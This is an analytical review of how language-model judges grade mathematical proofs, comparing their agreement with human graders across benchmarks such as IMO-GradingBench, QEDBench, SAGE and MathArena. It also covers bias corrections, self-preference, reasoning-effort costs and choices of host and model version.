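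| Judge | QWK, majority of 16 | QWK, MABGrader | Relative gain | Bias, majority of 16 | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0% | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | 37% | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 39% | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 30% | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The paper's main claim is that MABGrader beats ProofGrader by 26.4% in QWK, the average of the four relative gains in the table. But the baseline uses only ProofGrader's prompt, which the researchers ran 16 times on each of these four models, taking the most common grade. ProofGrader itself runs on o3, so the 26.4% doesn't establish that MABGrader is better than ProofGrader. MABGrader also makes 24 calls per solution, compared with the baseline's 16, and the best of the four judges scored no higher with MABGrader than with the baseline.

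Much of the improvement comes from correcting the average severity. Gemini 3 Pro's root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does, fell from 2.41 points to 1.96. But subtracting its average excess of 1.33 points from every grade would have achieved almost as much:

$$\sqrt{2.41^2 - 1.33^2} = 2.01$$

The same correction would give Kimi K2.5 an error of 1.78 points, far lower than MABGrader's 2.65, and Qwen3.5-27B an error of 2.32, slightly higher than MABGrader's 2.15. Estimating the correction would require some human-graded solutions, and these figures are slightly optimistic because the correction was fitted to the test solutions themselves. But subtracting a constant can't improve the correlation with human grades, whereas MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's from about 0.52 to 0.63.

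The tie rule also lowers grades. On one solution to Problem 5 with a human grade of 5, all 16 ordinary gradings by Gemini 3 Pro gave 7 points. One mentioned a wrong index but dismissed it as a typo. In MABGrader, the arguments for 5 and 7 both got the top rating, so the tie rule gave the lower grade, 5. That helps when a judge is too generous, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already too harsh.

Choosing which arguments get more ratings mainly saves money. Qwen3.5-27B reached a QWK of 0.40 with one rating per argument and 0.56 with five, which takes 40 ratings. MABGrader, which makes this choice, reached 0.57 with 16 ratings.

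### Training on planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues also automatically planted errors in solutions to produce training data. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a correct solution, the marking scheme and a target number of points for each item, and it wrote a flawed solution to match those targets. They then used a second prompt to have it grade the flawed solution and suggest changes. The process stopped when the solution passed two such checks in a row, or after five rounds. Experts graded a sample of 50 solutions and came within one point of the intended grade 83% of the time.

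The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models on about 200 of these solutions, from four competitions. The results below are for judges with both aids and reasoning turned off.

| Judge | QWK, USAMO 2025 | Bias, USAMO 2025 | QWK, ProofBench | Bias, ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.02 | +3.23 | 0.70 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 0.35 | +0.27 | 0.79 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 0.36 | +1.54 | 0.80 | +0.41 |
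| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 0.47 | +0.77 | 0.81 | −0.12 |

The gains on USAMO 2025 come partly from training on other flawed solutions to the same six problems. Without those solutions in its training data, the smaller model reached only 0.23. The improvement on ProofBench is better evidence that the training carries over to ordinary errors and new problems, at least for the smaller model.

The main change seems to be in severity, as with the judges Mahdavi and colleagues trained. Both models became much less generous, but without the aids they still could not grade the USAMO 2025 solutions. The smaller model's QWK went from 0.06 to 0.07 and the larger one's from −0.11 to 0.06, all close to chance.

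### High-school exam answers

People make different mistakes from models and write their solutions differently. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 224 answers that students had written in high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems, on topics such as trigonometric functions, sequences, derivatives and conic sections. These problems are far below olympiad level, and current models solve such problems almost perfectly, so the difficulty of the problems is unlikely to explain a judge's grading errors.

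The team converted the handwriting to text and translated it into English. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer and a reference answer showing how many points each stage was worth. For comparison, small and mid-sized language models wrote another 224 answers to the same problems in the role of a student, and people graded those too. Mao and colleagues count a grade as a failure if it differs from the human grade by at least two points. A two-point error is less serious here than on the olympiad scale, because their published examples are worth 14 points each.

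| Judge | Exact grade, student answers | Failures, student answers | Failures, model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person regraded 50 of the student answers, matched the first grade on 82% of them and was never off by more than one point, so ambiguous marking can't explain most of the judges' failures. The ranking of the judges is less informative. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, did worst here but was among the best in the study by Ospanov and colleagues when reasoning was turned on. Its QWK in that study was 0.61 with reasoning on and 0.29 with it off.

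All four judges failed more often on the students' answers than on the models', though for DeepSeek-V3.2 the difference is small enough to be chance. Mao and colleagues suggest that human errors are harder to grade because they are more varied and less predictable. They converted the passages where answers lost points into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and found that the students' errors were more scattered than the models', which formed tight clusters. They also had Qwen3-8B predict each next step of the reasoning. On average, the highest probability it gave to any token in the actual next step was 0.33 for the models' errors and 0.11 for the students'. Two other models gave similar results.

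These measurements show that the two kinds of errors differ, but they don't link surprising steps to wrong grades. Part of the gap also has simpler explanations. Only the students' answers were transcribed and translated, although the team removed those with serious transcription errors. The models were also told to show all their work in order, which makes an answer easier to grade.

Gemini 3 Pro misgraded 64 student answers by two points or more. In 41% of them, the dispute was over how many points to deduct for a mistake. In another 31%, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and the remaining 28% involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. One student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$, when it equals $\sin 2x$. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake but gave credit for the work that followed from the wrong function, awarding 11 points out of 14, compared with a human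 grade of 2.

GPT-5-mini's grading of the olympiad solution with the wrong graph had the same problem. Both judges identified the decisive error but deducted too few points for it.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the judges to focus on understanding and to give credit for correct reasoning even if the presentation was poor. Mao and colleagues tried four other prompts with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a failure rate of 28.7% with the original prompt. The rate rose to 33.9% when the judge first continued the student's reasoning, to 34.8% with an explicit checking step, and to 31.2% with a vote among several agents. It fell to 26.0% when the prompt included two graded answers to the same problem as examples. None of these prompts told the judge to stop giving credit after a serious error.

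The researchers also rewrote 72 misgraded answers in a standard textbook style, and 64 were still graded wrong by at least two points, so untidy writing is an unlikely cause. Skipped steps may still have caused the errors, because the rewriting could not add anything the student had left out.

### Undergraduate work and what it costs to grade

The most recent results are from Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten undergraduate work in partial differential equations, linear algebra and computer science. These are course problems, more advanced than the high-school exams but different in kind from olympiad problems. The judge sees a scan of the work and a list of possible deductions, and decides which apply. This is easier than grading from scratch because the possible errors are already listed. The score is balanced accuracy over the individual deductions, averaged across the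 three subjects.

On November 19, 2026, Vals AI listed 30 models, at least seven of them open-weight. TechNode reports that GLM 5.3 Flash's weights are available, and Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models") includes Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Build Fast with AI (2026) lists Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Gemma 4 as open models, and Qwen 3.5 397B is also open-weight. *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* describes Qwen 3.7 Plus as available only through its maker's service, so it is not open-weight.

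| Place | Judge | Weights | Score | Cost of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 91.30% | $69.08 |
| 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 90.49% | $20.17 |
| 3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | 89.83% | $3.93 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 89.46% | $18.26 |
| 5 | GLM 5.3 Flash | open | 89.25% | $1.55 |
| 6 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | closed | 89.15% | $4.99 |
| 8 | Inkling 2 Small | open | 88.57% | $4.36 |
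| 12 | Kimi K3 | open | 86.77% | $55.45 |
| 16 | MiniMax M3 | open | 85.53% | $3.60 |
| 17 | Qwen 3.5 397B | open | 85.53% | $3.29 |
| 18 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 85.38% | $2.78 |
| 25 | Gemma 4 31B | open | 82.78% | free |

GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 2 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 and cost about a forty-fifth as much. It averaged about 0.3 cents per grading over the benchmark's 545 gradings, compared with about 13 cents for Opus. Open-weight models were not always cheaper, though. Kimi K3, also open-weight, cost more than every closed model except Opus, while Claude Haiku 5.5 was cheap despite being closed.

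The 2-point gap at the top is too small to rely on. The linear algebra set contains only 27 real errors and makes up 30% of the overall score. Missing one more of them lowers the overall score by

$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{27} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

so four missed errors would account for the whole difference between first and fifth place.

All of the top ten judges missed real errors more often than they deducted points for correct work. To test how much of this was leniency, Vals AI added a sentence to the prompt for five models, telling them to apply every relevant deduction and not to give the student the benefit of the doubt. Scores moved by up to 4.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook GPT-6.1 Sol for first place among the five. The share of errors that Sonnet caught rose by 11 percentage points. In linear algebra, it had already identified most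 of the errors it originally let pass, but had excused them as typos or minor ambiguities. Kimi K3's results barely changed, which suggests that it had failed to detect the errors, a problem that a stricter prompt does not fix.

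## How the choice of judge changes scores and leaderboards

A model's score on a proof benchmark depends on the true share of its proofs that are correct, $p$, and on the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the correct proofs and a share $b$ of the flawed ones, the observed pass rate is

$$q = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose 30% of a model's proofs are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones. The model will score 27% + 14% = 41%, and about a third of that score comes from flawed proofs.

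### Five pass rates for the same proofs

The formula shows how far apart judges' scores can be on IMO-GradingBench. Grayzel published the precision and recall of his open-weight judges on all 1,000 proofs, which is enough to calculate their pass rates. For example, Gemma-4-31B accepted 325 (95.3%) of the 341 proofs that the human graders passed. Its precision was 64.0%, so it must have passed about 508 of the 1,000 proofs.

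All the figures in this table are derived this way. Those in the last two columns are based on the assumption that a judge's error rates would stay the same when it grades a weaker or stronger model.

| Judge or rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Pass rate, 34% correct | Pass rate, 10% correct | Pass rate, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of the three judges | 7% | 31% | 14% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 34% | 17% | 74% |
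| Majority of the three judges | 16% | 42% | 24% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 42% | 25% | 82% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 51% | 35% | 89% |

Gemma's pass rate is one and a half times the human graders' rate. DeepSeek's is almost the same as the human graders', but only because it accepted 63 flawed proofs and rejected 64 correct ones. At those error rates, the two kinds of mistake balance only when about 34% of the proofs are correct. On ProofBench, where the experts passed 22% of the proofs, DeepSeek passed 17%.

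The last two columns show a second effect. Every judge in the table overrates the weak model and underrates the strong one, so the distance between them shrinks. For two models with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$q_1 - q_2 = (a-b)(p_1-p_2).$$

For these judges and rules, $a-b$ is between 0.68 and 0.75, so a true difference of 10 points is measured as about 7. The number of proofs needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size. A benchmark that uses one of these judges therefore needs about twice as many proofs to separate two models as it would with perfect grading.

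### Correcting a score with human grades

If people grade a sample of the proofs, a group can estimate $a$ and $b$ and solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

If a judge with Gemma's error rates passes 45% of a new model's proofs, the corrected pass rate is (0.45 − 0.278) / (0.953 − 0.278), or 25.5%. When those error rates are estimated from 100 human-graded proofs, 34 of them correct, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, nearly all of it from uncertainty about how often the judge accepts flawed proofs.

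The correction also requires that the judge make mistakes at the same rates on the sample and on the proofs it is scoring. Grayzel's two benchmarks show what can happen otherwise. Here, the error rates from IMO-GradingBench are used to correct the same judges' pass rates on ProofBench:

| Judge | Pass rate on ProofBench | Corrected rate | Experts' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 10.1% | 21.6% |
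| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4% | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.8% | −4.4% | 21.6% |

All three corrections made the estimate worse, and one produced an impossible negative rate. The judges accepted fewer flawed proofs on ProofBench than on IMO-GradingBench, so the corrections subtracted too much.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models on one leaderboard. Suppose 30% of model X's proofs and 25% of model Y's are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs from either model, but it accepts 20% of X's flawed proofs and 30% of Y's. X scores 41% and Y scores 45%, which reverses their true order. Correcting both scores with the average error rates gives 25% for X and 31% for Y, so the order is still wrong. A correction that uses the same error rates for every model cannot change the ranking, because a higher observed score always gives a higher corrected one.

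An extreme case of this occurred in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*. Five versions of a small model, trained on different data, wrote proofs for 45 olympiad problems, and the reported grade was the average of three judges. One version often wrote no mathematics and instead repeated the problem statement for tens of thousands of characters. Both Gemini judges normally gave these texts 0 points. The Nemotron judge gave them 7 on all five of its attempts and called one a "perfect solution". A text graded 0, 0 and 7 averaged more than 2 points, whereas none of the five versions averaged more than 1.21 over all its proofs.

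The researchers had validated their judges on 90 human-graded proofs, but none was empty, so the validation could not reveal the problem. They added a rule that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade instead of the average when Nemotron's grade is the highest and the three grades span at least 4 points. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 attempts, 25 of them from that one version. Self-preference can't explain the pattern, since the small model belongs to the Qwen family and Nemotron is NVIDIA's.

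A safer correction uses a separate human-graded sample for each tested model. The group takes the judge's average over all of that model's proofs and adds the average of the human grade minus the judge's grade in the sample. If the sample is random, the result is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, but it is imprecise when the sample is small. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, 25 human-graded proofs give a margin of error of about 0.8 points on the 7-point scale, which is too wide to separate models with similar scores.

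### MathArena's jury for USAMO 2026

Dekoninck and colleagues had people review every solution when they graded USAMO 2026 for MathArena, so their results show how each judge affected the scores. Before grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote all the proofs in one format. It was told to remove repetition, such as restatements of the problem, and to put the argument into formal mathematical language without changing the content. The team checked by hand that it had done so.

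The rewriting was meant to reduce bias. The human graders found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, while GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. A judge might reward such differences, or favour a style that resembles its own. A common format should make both less likely, although Gemini wrote the final text of every proof, so a Gemini judge could still be grading a style similar to its own.

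GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded each proof with the marking scheme, and could run code to check calculations. The lowest grade counted, after a second round if the judges disagreed too much. Dekoninck and colleagues intended to hold a second round whenever grades differed by more than one point, but a bug raised the threshold to two, so some proofs missed the second round. They still recommend the one-point threshold.

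Taking the lowest of the three grades limits self-preference, because a judge that is generous to its own proofs can't raise the result above the lower of the other two grades. The rule doesn't protect against a judge that is too harsh on other models' proofs, or against an error that all three judges miss.

The human reviewers could read the judges' explanations, which made their work faster but may have influenced their grades. To save time on the two geometry problems, where many solutions contained pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every error, and focused on whether similar errors had received similar deductions. Any error that all the judges missed on those problems, which made up a third of the contest, would therefore have gone unpenalized in the final grades.

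The table converts the published percentages to points out of 42. The last four columns show how far the jury's grade and each single judge's grade were from the final grade. Bold marks the cases where a judge graded its own proofs.

| Author of the proofs | Final grade | Jury | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.00 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | **+0.25** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.25 | −0.25 | **+4.75** | +2.50 | 0 |
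| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.75 | −0.25 | +8.00 | **+5.00** | 0 |

The human review hardly changed the jury's totals. The published percentages are consistent with four attempts at each problem, or 24 proofs in all, so a change of 0.25 points would be a net correction of one point across those proofs. Larger corrections in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that the jury and the reviewers gave almost all proofs the same grade.

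Gemini and Claude were much too generous as single judges. Claude was about equally generous to its own proofs and Gemini's, measured by the share of lost points it gave back, which was 22% for its own proofs and 23% for Gemini's. The raw totals suggest self-preference, because Claude gave its own proofs 5 points too many and Gemini's only 2.5. However, Claude's proofs had lost 22.25 points and Gemini's 10.75, so there was more room to overrate Claude's.

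Gemini gave back 44% of the points that its own proofs had lost and 36% of those that Claude's had lost. At the lower rate, it would have overrated itself by 3.9 points instead of 4.75, so self-preference would account for about 0.9 points. With only six problems, a difference of that size could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 gave itself 0.25 points too many, but its proofs had lost only 2 points, so it had little room to overrate itself. General leniency explains most of the errors in the table, including why Gemini overrated Claude more than itself, since Claude's proofs had lost more points.

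GPT-5.4 alone was as accurate as the jury on these totals. A group could have saved the cost of the other two judges only if it had known in advance which of the three to keep.

All three judges ranked the three models in the same order as the human reviewers, but the gaps between the models' scores were less stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was 11.5 points after human review and 8.25 points with Gemini as the only judge. An error of this size would matter more between models with closer scores. Claude's final score was 47.0%, below Kimi K2.6 at 51.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 60.7%. With Gemini as the only judge, Claude had scored 66.1%, so a leaderboard that combined that score with the other models' final scores would have put Claude above both.

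Dekoninck and colleagues caution that proof contests are too small to compare models reliably, and they use them only to follow the field's progress. Even perfect judging would not make the contests large enough for reliable comparisons.

### Seven judges on university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with more advanced problems. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from ten subjects at the upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or higher counting as a pass. Seven judges then graded the same proofs with marking schemes.

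The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. Its first two columns and DeepSeek-V3's rate of rejecting correct proofs are published figures. The other entries were calculated with the pass-rate formula, which also reproduces DeepSeek-V3's pass rate from its two error rates.

| Judge | Pass rate | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of a true difference that remains |
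|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 23% |

Gonzalez and colleagues highlight DeepSeek-V3 as the judge whose pass rate was closest to the experts'. As with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on IMO-GradingBench, the match is partly due to errors that offset each other. DeepSeek-V3 accepted two in five flawed proofs and rejected more correct ones than any other judge. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was further from the experts', but it made fewer errors of both kinds.

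The last column matters more for a leaderboard. The experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs and 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's, a difference of 9.6 points. If each judge made errors at the same rates on both models' proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro would reduce the difference to about 5 points and Llama 4 Maverick to about 2. With 272 proofs per model, chance could easily hide or reverse a 2-point gap.

The judges' bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average grade was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 too low and Grok 4's was 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges are too lenient in discrete mathematics, where arguments can look rigorous without being so, and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept standard steps without a full derivation.

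Some of this pattern would appear even if a judge were equally good at every subject. The tested models did badly in combinatorics, where experts passed 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, and very well in complex analysis. When more of the proofs are flawed, a judge has more chances to pass a bad proof and fewer to fail a good one. With DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, the pass rate would be about 19 points too high in a subject where 40% of the proofs were correct, and 10 points too low in one where 95% were. Separate error rates for each subject would show how much of the bias is due to the mathematics itself.

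A judge that is more lenient in some subjects than others can favor some models, because models fail in different subjects. In graph theory, the experts passed 89.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs, 42.1% of o3-deep-research's and 15.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A judge that is lenient on flawed graph theory proofs therefore raises Claude's score far more than Gemini's, even if it applies the same standard to both.

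Changing the marking scheme had a smaller effect than changing the judge. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the judges a stricter scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without a derivation. Gemini 3 Pro's average grade from the judges fell from 0.957 to 0.926 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.883 to 0.866, so their order did not change. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's grades and the experts' was 0.69 with the original scheme and 0.67 with the stricter one. The experts had used the original scheme, so a judge that applied the stricter one faithfully should have agreed with them less. The correlation fell only slightly, which suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro largely did not apply the extra restrictions.

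GPT-5.2 Pro was also the closest to the experts across the widest range of subjects. It had an advantage because it wrote the first drafts of the marking schemes. The experts revised the drafts to match their own standards, but a scheme may still be easier for a judge to apply if that judge helped to write it.

### When every judge misses the same error

Comparing several judges is a useful check on a ranking, but their agreement is limited evidence that the ranking is right. In one QEDBench algebra problem, o3-deep-research had to show that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, but its proof assumed this. A human expert noticed the circular argument and gave the proof half marks. All seven judges missed it, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 gave the proof full marks.

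MathArena's lowest-score rule would not have helped here, because none of the judges found the error. If one tested model made such mistakes more often than the others, every judge would overrate it, and switching judges would not change its rank. Only human grades would reveal the problem, which is a reason to have people check some of the proofs that all the judges accepted, as well as those they disagreed on.

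### A new version of the same judge

A leaderboard that runs for a year or more may have to change judges, and even a newer version of the same model can shift the scores. *Splicing Hints* compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders of the same proofs with the same marking schemes. In its October 2026 results, the older version gave 0.34 points more on average on the 0-to-7 scale. On the 90 human-graded proofs, the newer version agreed better with the human grades on every measure, including correlation (0.77, compared with 0.74 for the older version).

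A shift of 0.34 points is large compared with the differences such studies try to detect. The main method in *Splicing Hints* raised a small model's average grade from 0.97 to 1.15 points. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded the improved model and Gemini 3.1 Pro the original one, the change of judge would have added almost twice as much as the method did. With the judges swapped, the method would have appeared to make the model worse. The researchers therefore consider it invalid to compare models graded by different judges, and they used the same three judges throughout.

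The size and even the direction of the shift between judges depend on the proofs, so subtracting 0.34 from the older judge's grades would not reliably correct them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave partial credit to proofs that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 0, but it was less willing to give full marks. Most proofs in this study were poor, so the extra partial credit outweighed the withheld full marks and made the older judge more generous overall. For a model that solves nearly every problem, the older judge could be the harsher of the two.

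The safest way to change judges is to regrade every proof with the new one, so that all scores on the leaderboard come from the same judge. This is only possible if the proofs were kept. If regrading everything costs too much, both judges can grade a sample of proofs from each tested model, which at least shows whether the change affects some models more than others.

An open-weight judge makes it easier to keep the same judge over time, but the group also has to control how the model runs. Grayzel rented his three open-weight judges through a service that sent each request to one of several hosts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran on ten hosts and Gemma ran almost entirely on one, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement with the human graders varied more between runs. Three judges are too few to show that the hosts caused the variation, but Grayzel still advises choosing one host and recording which host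 answered each request.

### Judges that take part in the solving

Regrading finished solutions with a different judge does not measure the full effect of the choice of judge if the judge also influences the solutions. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 52 hard mathematics problems, with up to 20 turns per problem. On each turn, a model could ask the judge about an intermediate claim or submit a final solution. The judge had a reference derivation and could answer questions only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

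In this arrangement, a wrong answer from the judge can misstate the score and also lead the model to abandon a good approach or build on a false claim. The pass-rate formula no longer applies, because the true rate $p$ depends on the judge. A group has to run all the models again to find out how another judge would have affected the ranking.

Yue and colleagues used Grok-4.1-fast as the judge for every model, which keeps the comparison consistent. Grok-4.1-fast was also one of the six tested models, so it received feedback from a copy of itself. The tested copy might phrase questions in ways the judge can easily interpret, or share the judge's misunderstandings. This kind of test provides only suggestive evidence about judges that grade finished proofs.

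### Scores near a cutoff

Small errors matter most when a score has to reach a threshold. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, the company behind the coding agent of the same name, tested eight models on the six problems of IMO 2026. Model judges graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them. DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 30 of 42 points, one above the gold medal cutoff of 29, in a run that cost about a 140th as much as Claude Fable 5's.

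The price difference is so large that no plausible grading error would change it much, but a two-point error could change the medal. In Moshkov and colleagues' entry to the same contest, a jury of models gave about 32 points to proofs that the official graders marked at 30. If Cline's judges overscored DeepSeek's proofs by the same amount, the proofs deserved 28 points, one short of gold.

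## Reasoning effort, repeated calls and the cost of a grading run

When a score is this close to a cutoff, a group can let the judge reason for longer or have it grade each proof several times. Both raise the cost of the run:

$$\text{cost} = \text{gradings} \times \text{calls per grading} \times (\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price})$$

The judge's hidden reasoning is billed as output and can make up most of the cost. In Grayzel's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof. At $12 per million tokens, this reasoning cost 2.9 of the 3.5 cents spent on each proof. The rest covered reading the problem and both solutions and writing the verdict.

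A budget also needs a small allowance for failed calls. Under 2% of Grayzel's calls returned no usable grade at first, some because the judge was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 32,000 output tokens. At Gemini's price, a call that runs to the limit costs about 38 cents, which is more than ten ordinary gradings cost together.

### What more reasoning buys

Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 200 proofs at two effort settings. At high effort it used about 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and the cost of the run rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Its agreement with the human graders was 84.0% both times. Ten verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse. The margin of error for the difference is about 3 points, so high effort could still raise or lower agreement slightly.

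GPT-OSS-120B gained much more from extra reasoning. Its agreement on the exploratory sample rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. A judge that failed every proof in that sample would have reached 68.5% agreement, so by this measure GPT-OSS was hardly useful at minimal effort. Even the highest setting cost only a sixth of a cent per grading, so there is little reason to limit its reasoning to save money.

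Naik and colleagues found that higher effort made every judge more self-consistent. This is compatible with Gemini's flat result, because a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose a judge accepts a flawed proof in 70% of its runs. Three runs will all agree 37% of the time. If higher effort raises the acceptance rate to 95%, three runs will all agree 86% of the time, but the judge will be wrong more often.

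Their results for Gemini fit this explanation. At low effort, Gemini had the highest average balanced accuracy of any judge they tested, so high effort can't have improved its average accuracy, though it did improve its consistency. For the open-weight judges, high effort improved both accuracy and consistency on a subset of 400 proofs, in line with Grayzel's result for GPT-OSS. The results probably differ because Gemini already reasons at some length by default, while GPT-OSS at minimal effort has little room to check a proof.

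*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found similar differences between models on an easier task. The judges scored 900 short conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.79 at every setting. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 at low effort, then levelled off. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 did worse at low effort than with no reasoning.

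The effort setting also doesn't reliably predict cost. In Frohn's test, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 716 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 417 at high effort, so medium cost more. Gemini 3.1 Pro used between 100 and 124 reasoning tokens at every setting, far fewer than on Grayzel's olympiad proofs. A group therefore needs a trial run on its own proofs to estimate the cost.

### Repeated calls

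Grayzel graded the 200 validation proofs four times with each open-weight judge. The last column of the table shows the results when a proof passes only if the same judge accepts it in three separate runs.

| Judge or rule | Lowest run | Highest run | Average | Same judge must pass it three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.9% | 87.5% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
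| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Majority of the three judges | 85.5% | 89.0% | 87.4% | |
| Unanimity of the three judges | 89.5% | 91.5% | 90.2% | |

Accepting a proof only when all three runs passed it raised the agreement of GPT-OSS and Gemma by almost 4 points. A majority vote over the same three runs helped much less, giving GPT-OSS only 84.7% agreement. The improvement therefore comes from the stricter rule, which suits these two judges because they mostly err by accepting flawed proofs. Huang and colleagues also found that rejecting a proof after a single failed run works better than a majority vote.

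The rule would be less useful on a set where most proofs are correct, because it would reject more good proofs and catch fewer bad ones.

Majority voting did not help in Frohn's study either. Going from one call to seven raised kappa by at most 0.02 and did not significantly improve accuracy. The judges were so consistent that the extra calls mostly repeated the first answer.

Naik and colleagues ran the same prompt up to seven times with two open-weight judges. The share of proofs on which every verdict matched fell only slowly as they added runs. If verdicts were equally uncertain on all proofs, a judge whose verdicts matched on 77% of proofs after three runs would have matching verdicts on only 54% after seven. The slow decline suggests that the uncertainty is concentrated in a limited number of proofs and that repeated calls on the rest are mostly wasted.

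Varying the instructions can be a better use of extra calls. Open-weight judges did better with the 12-call ensemble without high reasoning effort than with a single high-effort call, except that GPT-OSS-120B had higher balanced accuracy with the single call.

### Hosts and versions

Grayzel suspected that changing hosts might have added to the variation between runs, but chance is enough to explain it. If two runs of a judge disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ proofs, and the verdicts vary independently, the standard deviation of its agreement between runs is

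$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

Naik and colleagues' figures for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench imply a $d$ of about 15%, which would give a standard deviation of 1.9 points on 200 proofs. Grayzel measured standard deviations of 2.4 points for DeepSeek, 2.2 for GPT-OSS and 1.1 for Gemma, but four runs are too few to establish that the underlying values differ. The hosts may still matter, but measuring their effect would require sending the same proofs to each host.

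OpenRouter's page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* listed 20 hosts for the model in late November 2026. Users can easily keep to one host, because OpenRouter lets them choose or exclude any of them. Output prices ranged from $0.15 to $0.95 per million tokens, so the choice of host can change the bill about sixfold. Speeds ranged from 11 to 822 tokens per second.

The group also has to fix the version of the weights, because "DeepSeek-V4-Flash" now refers to at least two models. Hosts still offer the April 2026 weights (OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423*, for example), while Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* offers a July release with "substantially stronger results" than the earlier preview. A paper that names its judge only as DeepSeek-V4-Flash doesn't identify which one graded the proofs. But anyone who has kept a copy of the April weights can still use them.

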